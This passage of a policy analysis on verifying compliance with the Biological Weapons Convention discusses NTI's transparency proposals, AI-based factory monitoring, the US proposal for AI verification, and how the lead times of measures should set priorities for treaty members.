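NTI avoids the argument over whether full verification is possible. Stiefel and colleagues use "enhanced transparency" for measures that go further than today's confidence-building measures but stop short of a complete verification system. They drew their options from research, interviews and a workshop with more than 30 participants, and sorted them into ways to collect and analyse data, procedures for doing so, and institutions to run the work. The procedures include remote monitoring, scientific exchanges, voluntary reviews by other states and channels for whistleblowers.

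Their six recommendations start with a shared threat model, a description of the kinds of weapons programme the measures should detect, which members would update as the science changed. The other five are to test whether AI can find meaningful warning signs in public information, run trial site visits that include sampling, improve the CBMs, create a joint process for assessing compliance, and strengthen the treaty's support unit until it can grow into a full organisation.

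The trial visits could be especially valuable because they would provide evidence on one of the disputes of 2001, which was whether visitors can learn enough to be reassured without learning trade secrets. Governments and companies have argued about this for decades. A few volunteers could open different kinds of site to visitors, then record what the visitors could and couldn't establish and what the hosts said they had to reveal.

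Participation in the CBMs has improved. According to CBW Events (2025), members had submitted 117 returns for the year by December 2025, the sixth record in a row, though that is still only about 62% of members. Delegates noted that the draft report then under discussion would give the support unit more work without more money.

### Monitoring a factory without learning its secrets

Researchers in the VERIBIO project at Hamburg's two main universities are looking for a technical answer to the industry's objection. They want to detect weapons-related activity during development or production. University of Hamburg's *VERIBIO* describes an early-warning method they are developing for industrial bioprocesses, such as growing microbes at large scale to make a product. The method is meant to keep the details of the process confidential. The researchers are also interviewing people in industry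 and working with a German biotechnology association to find out what companies would accept.

The method uses an AI model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and flags changes that might mean someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. UNIDIR describes the research as early-stage. If the method works, a company might be able to show that it was growing what it had declared without revealing its recipe.

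False alarms could still be a problem, because hidden violations are likely to be very rare. For example, if one of 1,000 monitored plants had switched to a harmful strain, a detector that catches 90% of switches and wrongly flags 5% of the other plants would produce about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. Following up each alarm with a second, independent check that had the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to two or three, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the switch from 90% to 81%.

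Members would therefore need to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. A confidential question to the company would be a reasonable response to the first alarm, but a public accusation would be wrong about 98% of the time. The detector also can't monitor plants that aren't in the system, and a government with a secret programme would have good reason to keep its plant out. VERIBIO's approach is better suited to stopping the misuse of declared factories than to finding hidden ones.

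### Investigating an attack

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism already covers the last stage on the map. It lets governments ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The UN used it in Syria in 2013 after reports of chemical attacks, but has never used it for a biological attack.

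Its readiness depends on what those nominated experts and laboratories can do between emergencies. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) was written partly by specialists from public health and defence laboratories in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Canada and Sweden. Laboratories like these need to keep trained staff and reliable methods available for an investigation that may not come for years. A team would also need to reach the site quickly, since patients recover or die and traces of an agent can disappear.

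AI could make the scientific part of an investigation easier. Zakaria and Naik suggest using it to model how an outbreak spread and to help work out whether an agent evolved naturally or was engineered. An AI-designed agent might stand out because it had no close natural relative. But investigators would need other evidence to determine who engineered an agent, and whether it escaped from a government or private laboratory or was released deliberately.

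The mechanism covers only alleged use, so it cannot investigate a suspected programme when no attack has been alleged. The University of Hamburg page stresses that the mechanism is no substitute for one under the treaty itself. It may still discourage a government from attacking if that government expects investigators to trace the attack.

### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC and develop an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of US opposition to verification talks. Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

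Little followed in the next three months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that the government published no plan to go with it. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the Working Group's December session. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, listed uses for AI that included helping states complete their CBM returns, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, detecting outbreaks early and screening DNA orders.

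DiNanno said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than the president's. The closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. The speakers also sidestepped audience questions about how to ensure that an AI system worked and how to maintain confidence in it. On the same day, Russia blocked agreement on an agenda at the BWC's annual meeting, so its praise in September had not made it easier to work with.

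AI could still be useful within the existing treaty. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the proposed system can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*. They want purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, with people making the final judgements on compliance.

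The hardest part of the president's promise to meet is that "everyone can trust" the system. A government flagged by an AI system would ask who had trained it, on what data, and why it had flagged them. Systems that search public information would also collect far more on countries whose scientists publish freely than on countries that keep their research secret, so they could cast the most suspicion on the states with the least to hide. Members could partly correct for this by comparing each country with its own past record, but that wouldn't reveal a programme that had been secret from the start.

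Fluegel recommends treating the speech mainly as a political opportunity. Members could ask the United States to provide AI tools for CBMs and for biomedical research in poorer countries, which would fit Article X and appeal to an administration that wants to export American technology. This seems more achievable than a verification system, though members would need to leave out the riskier biological AI tools.

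### What the Working Group's draft would do

The 2022 Review Conference put verification back on the agenda after what its president, Bencini, called a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript. UNIDIR (2023) described the Working Group's talks as the first formal discussion of verification under the BWC in 20 years.

As of December 2025, the Working Group's draft proposed another working group, open to all members, rather than a verification system. The new group would develop measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. It would also consider possible methods and techniques, which would give members a chance to repeat the VEREX exercise with modern technology. Revill and colleagues have called for such a "VEREX 2.0", as has NTI.

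Members still disagree about whether the measures should be legally binding. Revill and colleagues note that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has consistently called for a return to negotiations on a binding protocol. For decades, US officials responded to such appeals with what Fluegel calls "tepid and ambiguous statements". The 2022 mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's draft, refers to "possible legally-binding measures", and the December 2025 proposal for the new group used a similar phrase. Supporters of a protocol can read this wording as permission to negotiate one, but the word "possible" also lets opponents argue that they have made no commitment.

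By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Dutch facilitator found a compromise by using language from Article I of the treaty. This may have helped delegates avoid a new argument over definitions, one of the subjects of the failed protocol talks. They also agreed on the whole section on CBMs, after the United States and Iran both asked for more time to consider a text that balanced changes to the forms with voluntary measures.

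Even if the Tenth Review Conference accepts all this in 2027, binding verification would still be years away. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If the new group finished a protocol in time for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032, and governments ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect in about 2036. Voluntary visits, better CBMs and trials of new technology could begin much sooner.

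### Is an agreement realistic?

James Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". In August 2026, Lewis argued that an agreement requires a shared view of the threat, a shared belief that governments need to deal with it, and a small number of participants. The Cuban Missile Crisis produced the first two for nuclear weapons, but Lewis saw no equivalent for AI, and thought China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss its risks seriously with the United States. In Lewis's view, the UN has too many members to be a good place to start, but an agreement without China would have limited value. China might also use negotiations to slow American progress.

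Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. The claim that they are hard to use is stronger than the claim that they are easy to make, because making effective weapons was often difficult in the programmes that Cross and Carus studied. Lewis also says that nobody has used biological weapons except in two small incidents, but this overlooks Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters of 2001.

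Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, argues more hopefully that verification may now be technically feasible even if it wasn't in the past. Since the protocol talks, investigators have gained better ways to trace the origin of microbes and far more public data to search. Revill accepts that what is technically possible still goes well beyond what governments consider politically feasible and are willing to pay for.

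The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Lewis's objections are mainly political and Revill's optimism is mainly technical. Lewis is also writing about new limits on AI, while Revill wants to strengthen a treaty that almost every country has already joined. That treaty gives members a legal starting point, but they decide by consensus, so Lewis's warning about large negotiations is highly relevant.

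Better technology can't make up for a lack of consent. Revill and colleagues argue that even the best techniques will be of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking them. Lentzos (2025), a biological weapons specialist at King's, writes that a joint study by VERTIC and King's similarly finds that technology can't replace political cooperation.

Political openings can arrive suddenly, as in 1991 and September 2025. In 2025 nobody had a tested verification system ready, and the opening produced little more than a lunchtime presentation. Governments that doubt a treaty-wide agreement is possible could still join a few others in the trial visits that NTI recommends, which would not need consensus. If visitors could confirm that work was peaceful without exposing a company's secrets, one of the main objections from 2001 would be much weaker, and if they still couldn't tell, sceptics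 would have better evidence than they have now.

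## How should short-horizon judgements set priorities?

The BWC has four staff and 18 days of formal meetings in 2026, so its members can't act on every warning about AI. Many judgements about AI hold for only two or three years, while members take their main decisions every five years. The weight they give such a judgement when choosing a measure should depend on how long the measure takes to work and how easily they could change it if the judgement proved wrong.

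### The latest useful decision date

A measure helps in time only if members adopt it early enough for it to be working when the threat arrives. The latest useful decision date is the year when experts expect the threat to matter, minus the measure's lead time:

latest useful decision date = expected year of the threat − lead time

This example is illustrative and does not come from the treaty or the works cited. Suppose experts expect a threat to matter from 2029 and a safeguard takes three years to set up. Members would have had to adopt it by 2026. If the Tenth Review Conference adopts it in 2027, it will work from 2030, a year late. If members leave it to the Eleventh in 2032, it will work from 2035. The table shows the same threat with other lead times.

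| Lead time | Latest useful decision date | If adopted in 2027 | If adopted in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | Works in 2028, a year early | Works in 2033, four years late |
| 2 years | 2027 | Works in 2029, on time | Works in 2034, five years late |
| 3 years | 2026 | Works in 2030, a year late | Works in 2035, six years late |
| 5 years | 2024 | Works in 2032, three years late | Works in 2037, eight years late |

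Experts will rarely agree on a single year, but the calculation also works with a range of dates. Suppose they give a 30% chance that the threat matters from 2029, 30% from 2031 and 20% from 2034, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. If members adopt the safeguard in 2027, and it takes three years to put in place, the expected time without protection is 0.3 years. If they wait until 2032, it is 3.2 years. Delegates don't need to know which date is right to see that waiting adds an average of nearly three years without protection.

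Lead times are also uncertain, and the BWC's record suggests that planners should assume long ones. In 2022 members decided to develop a science body and a cooperation mechanism, and four years later neither exists. If the 2027 conference creates the science body and the body reports in 2028, the lead time will have been six years. In the worked example, a safeguard adopted in 2027 with a six-year lead time would start working in 2033, four years late.

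A judgement made in 2027 that holds for three years expires in 2030, just as a safeguard that takes three years to set up starts working. By then, AI could have changed so much that the safeguard addresses the wrong tool. A short-lived judgement can therefore justify a quick measure by itself, but a slow measure needs another reason that will still hold after the forecast expires.

### Filling the gap

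When even the next Review Conference is too late, members need interim measures. The Working Group's Chair warned in August 2026 against waiting until 2032 and suggested "bridging steps", according to a United Nations transcript. The draft describes the two mechanisms and the planned verification group only in their permanent form, so members could put interim arrangements in the 2027 conference's final document.

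The Chair did not specify the steps. For the science body, a small group of experts could begin work in 2027 under provisional rules and with donated money, while members settle the permanent budget and appointments. Governments could also act at home, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers. In the worked example, an interim measure with a one-year lead time would take effect in 2028 and have to last two years, until the permanent safeguard took over. If members did not start work on the permanent safeguard until 2032, the interim measure would have to last seven years.

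Members could also create more chances to decide. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that when the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work, it passed the task to the next year's Meeting of States Parties, which adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020. If the 2027 conference did the same with the unfinished safeguard in the example and members agreed on it in 2028, the safeguard would work from 2031, four years sooner than if they waited for the Eleventh Review Conference. Some governments want to limit what the annual meeting can decide, but they could accept delegating a single task to the meeting without giving it general powers.

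### Sorting measures by how much they depend on a forecast

Some measures would be worth having whatever happens to AI, while others make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Members could sort proposals into standing, forecast-based and triggered measures, and review each type differently. The sorting and the review schedule are suggestions based on how quickly judgements about AI go out of date, not existing BWC practice or published recommendations.

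| Type | Examples | Review | If members can't agree at the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Capacity to investigate attacks, better CBM returns | Every five years, based on how well it works | It continues |
| Forecast-based | Guidance on particular AI tools | Every year, with an end date at most three years away | It lapses on its end date |
| Triggered | An expert group that meets after a stated test result | Every year, to check that someone is still running the test | It stays ready |

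**Standing measures** can take years to set up and still be useful, because their value doesn't depend on a particular AI system. Investigators need trained staff and reliable laboratories whether an attacker used a chatbot, a genome model or neither. Scenario workshops and acquisition path analysis can help members identify these measures.

Reviewers should check whether these measures work. A team that investigates alleged attacks could run exercises and publish how quickly it reached a site and how many laboratories identified a test sample correctly. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, report similar advice from a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants thought that a disease-detection system nobody uses in ordinary times would probably not work, or not be trusted, in an emergency.

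Parts of a standing measure may still become outdated. Members rarely change the CBM forms, so a question about a specific kind of AI tool could stay on them long after the tool had disappeared. Members could keep lasting questions, such as those about laboratories and past weapons work, in the main forms and put questions about AI in an annex that experts update every year or two.

**Forecast-based measures** include advice on which biological AI tools governments should watch most closely. Each should state the judgement behind it, when that judgement was made and when the guidance expires. Members could use the annual reports that delegates agreed on in August to renew or correct the guidance. If a 2028 report finds that AI agents can combine several low-rated tools to do something dangerous, members should immediately change or withdraw any 2027 guidance that treats each tool separately,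 without waiting for the Eleventh Review Conference.

**Triggered measures** apply the if-then approach that the National Academies recommended. For instance, members could agree to convene an expert group within three months if at least 20% of novices with AI completed the central tasks in a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial. They would also need to settle who runs the test, who pays for it and who must respond.

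The last of these is easy to neglect. According to Buchanan and colleagues, participants at Livermore said many improved ways of detecting outbreaks had failed because officials did not know what to do with the data or who was responsible for acting on them. A trigger would fail in the same way if the result reached 189 governments and each waited for another to respond.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response, so most of the work on a triggered measure has to be done before the trigger. Suppose the test result comes in 2028, the threat begins to matter a year later and the response takes three years. The response will not be ready until 2031, two years late. If members have already agreed the text, found the money and chosen the people, and only six months of work remain, the response will be ready in time.

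### What happens when members can't agree

The BWC works by consensus, so what happens to a measure when a review ends without agreement matters almost as much as the review itself. A single government can block consensus to end a measure that needs renewal, or to preserve one that continues until members agree to end it.

CBW Events records that in February 2026 some delegates wanted each Review Conference to renew the two mechanisms, while others wanted them to continue until a conference ended them. The August draft leans towards renewal. That seems the wrong default for a science body, because members will need scientific advice whichever forecasts turn out to be right. Renewal seems better suited to guidance on a particular AI tool. If the guidance lapses because one government objects, members lose a document that they would soon have had to rewrite, and individual governments can go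 on using it.

According to the same February reports, some states also feared that the science body would react too slowly to events if only a Review Conference could set up temporary working groups on urgent topics. A trigger agreed in 2027 could solve part of this problem, since members would have consented in advance, but it wouldn't help with a development that nobody had foreseen.

### Why near-term judgements should lead

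The best argument for giving near-term judgements a large role is that people can check them. By 2029 anyone will be able to see whether a model reached a stated score in 2028, and a panel that was wrong can find out why. People who make a claim about 2045 get no such feedback, and most of the diplomats who relied on it will have moved on by then. Checking limits how long members go on acting on a mistake.

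Acting too late also does more harm than acting too early. In the worked example, if the threat arrives in 2031 instead of 2029, members who adopt a safeguard in 2027 will pay to run it for a year before they need it. If they wait until 2032 to adopt one and the threat arrives in 2029, they will have no protection for six years. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned the Working Group of "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover", The Brussels Times reported. Even a small chance of that would justify paying for some safeguards that turn out to be early.

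Governments may also lose interest if they wait. Buchanan and colleagues describe "boom-and-bust" White House attention to biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations. Money and attention rose after the anthrax letters, Ebola and COVID-19 and then fell. The combination of AI and biology was a "boutique issue" at Livermore's previous biosecurity workshop, but two years later, by March 2026, it was "center stage". If that interest follows the usual pattern, members have limited time to use it.

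This is a good reason for members to act soon, but not necessarily to spend the money on AI. Participants at Livermore complained that successive US strategies had set similar priorities for two decades without consistent funding to carry them out. Governments worried about AI today could pay for laboratories and trained investigators that would still be useful after the worry faded.

### Treaty text should outlast the forecast

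Near-term judgements are least suited to decisions about the treaty's wording. The purpose-based ban doesn't depend on a forecast and, as CBW Events points out, covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. A list of dangerous AI tools in a binding text would date quickly. Members would need consensus to update it, so it could stay in force for many years after the tools had gone out of use. A government could also claim that anything missing from the list was allowed.

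Bijl and colleagues also conclude that members should leave the definition of a biological weapon alone and work on applying it. They propose practical indicators, including signs of technical risk and of negligence. If members keep these indicators in guidance rather than in the treaty, they can update them as technology changes. Based on a two-year judgement about AI, members could reasonably add or remove an indicator, but they shouldn't change what the indicators are meant to detect.

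Work on the treaty's long-term health also needs some protection from being displaced by current events. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from an international organisation of scientists who work on disarmament, sets a medium-term aim of helping governments anticipate new risks and a longer-term aim of strengthening norms and compliance while international cooperation is weakening. The longer-term work has no latest useful decision date, because nobody can name the year when a weaker norm will start to matter, so a body that ranked everything by deadline would keep postponing it.

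### What urgent topics push aside

The more time delegates spend on AI, the less they have for other threats. One-person delegations already struggled to follow the parallel talks in August 2026, and a new group on AI would not give them more delegates. If the proposed Review Group met for six hours a day and spent two of its four days on AI, all other scientific subjects would share the remaining 12 hours each year.

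In the UNIDIR commentary *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of biological threats, including attacks on agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies) and AI-enabled risks.

The Livermore workshop gives some reasons to take this concern seriously. Participants generally agreed that the main threat from state programmes had traditionally been to agriculture and food. That is probably too strong, because the US and Soviet programmes also developed weapons against people, but attacks on crops and livestock were a large part of both. Participants also discussed possible future weapons, including new ones against crops, an illness meant to incapacitate troops without killing them, and microbes that contaminate fuel at military bases. They called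 these scenarios highly speculative, though the BWC's ban would cover such weapons.

Participants were also sceptical about the threat of AI helping terrorists, which gets the most attention in tests of AI. They argued that most terrorist groups want dramatic attacks that the public will immediately link to them, and that a disease outbreak might not look like an attack at first. Apocalyptic groups care less about this, but participants considered them too few and too small to develop biological weapons. They expected storage, transport and delivery to remain difficult even with AI.

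This argument is stronger for political groups than for apocalyptic ones. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, so at least one apocalyptic group has been large enough to run a serious programme. Still, a panel that looks only at what a novice can learn from AI will miss the actors who most worried the workshop participants. Participants thought Russia and North Korea probably have significant stockpiles of biological weapons, though some pointed out that little public evidence supports such assessments.

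News about AI also tends to focus on change, while priorities should depend on the level of risk and on what members can do about it. Suppose AI raises the annual risk of one kind of attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, while the risk of another stays at 0.5%. The first risk has tripled and will get more news coverage, but the second attack is still more likely. If the two attacks would be equally harmful, a measure that cuts the second risk by a third (about 0.17 percentage points) is slightly better than one that halves the first (0.15 points). Members would never consider the better measure if they discussed only what was new.

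Organising scientific reviews by actor and target instead of by technology could help keep AI from crowding out other threats. Experts would consider how state programmes, terrorist groups and insiders might each attack people, agriculture and materiel, and ask what AI changes in each case. They would have to cover a state's attack on crops, for example, even in a year when AI had made no difference to it, and readers would easily notice if they left it out. Members could also reserve part of each year's agenda for threats that have nothing to do with AI.

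### Threat claims in treaty politics

A government can use a warning about biological weapons to serve its own interests. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. According to the Livermore summary, Russia's "information confrontation" strategy has greatly undermined the treaty's effectiveness. Participants also warned that in a crisis accusations may spread faster than scientific evidence. Old accusations can also return as proposals for reform. In August 2026 Russia pressed members to consider its idea for CBM returns on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events.

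A government could cite a secret test to accuse a rival of building a dangerous AI model, or exaggerate what a biological AI tool can do to justify refusing to export it. Countries that already see export controls as a way to keep them out of advanced biology would have more reason to distrust even honest warnings. Short horizons make this misuse easier because there is little time to check an urgent claim.

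But political claims don't always damage the treaty. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, list the Russian charges among the events that spurred members to resume discussions on verification. After a false accusation, governments can see that they have no trusted way to disprove one.

Members can't stop governments from making political claims, but they can make it harder to present those claims as science. The science body could assess only what a technology can do and leave accusations against particular states to the treaty's compliance procedures. It could also refuse to endorse findings when its members haven't seen the evidence. It would then sometimes fail to endorse a true warning based on secret intelligence, but governments could still act on that warning, and the body would keep the trust it needs for future warnings.

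### Is the treaty still the place to act?

All of this assumes that the BWC is worth the effort, and the Livermore summary gives reasons to doubt how much effort it deserves. Buchanan and colleagues write that two years earlier the treaty "looked central" to strengthening the norm against biological weapons, investigating outbreaks and exposing offenders. They still call it important, but say it has proved unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members and was designed for a twentieth-century problem. They want to keep the treaty and add other arrangements tailored to different parts of the problem, starting with a trade association for biotechnology companies. Several workshop participants preferred stronger rules among a few willing countries to weak rules that everyone could accept.

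NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, published in September 2026, is more hopeful about the treaty and argues that members' decisions over the following months will determine whether it can adapt to new risks. NTI acknowledges that agreement would be only a first step, since new bodies will achieve little without money, expertise and political support. It also stresses what governments, scientists and companies do between Review Conferences, and suggests that outside organisations could help small delegations with training and analysis.

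Each view reflects its source's perspective. NTI takes part in the BWC process and recommends a larger role for organisations like itself. The Livermore workshop aimed to examine biosecurity mainly from an American point of view, at a time when the US government was withdrawing from several international bodies. Some of the treaty's apparent decline since 2024 may therefore reflect a change in US policy more than a change in the treaty negotiations.

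The two are fairly close on the facts. SIPRI similarly concluded from the treaty's 50th anniversary in 2025 that the norm against biological weapons remains strong but is difficult to turn into effective institutions. Livermore's criticism about powerful members is hard to dispute, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation. But Livermore's proposed additions would not solve that problem, because a trade association can't investigate a state's secret programme, and a coalition of friendly countries would leave out the governments that its members suspect most.

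Lead times can help divide the work. A few willing governments could issue guidance on AI tools, or agree on a trigger and a response, without waiting for consensus. If they did so in 2027 and took a year to implement it, they would be ready a year before the threat in the worked example mattered. Standing measures, such as investigation capacity and better returns, gain more from wide membership because they work best when they include countries that don't trust one another. They would still be useful if they took until 2030 to set up.

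Smaller groups would have to take care that countries outside them did not see their guidance as another export control. They could publish the guidance, invite any BWC member to join, and share their results with the Working Group's successors. The Eleventh Review Conference could then draw on about four years of experience when considering whether to extend the arrangements to all members.
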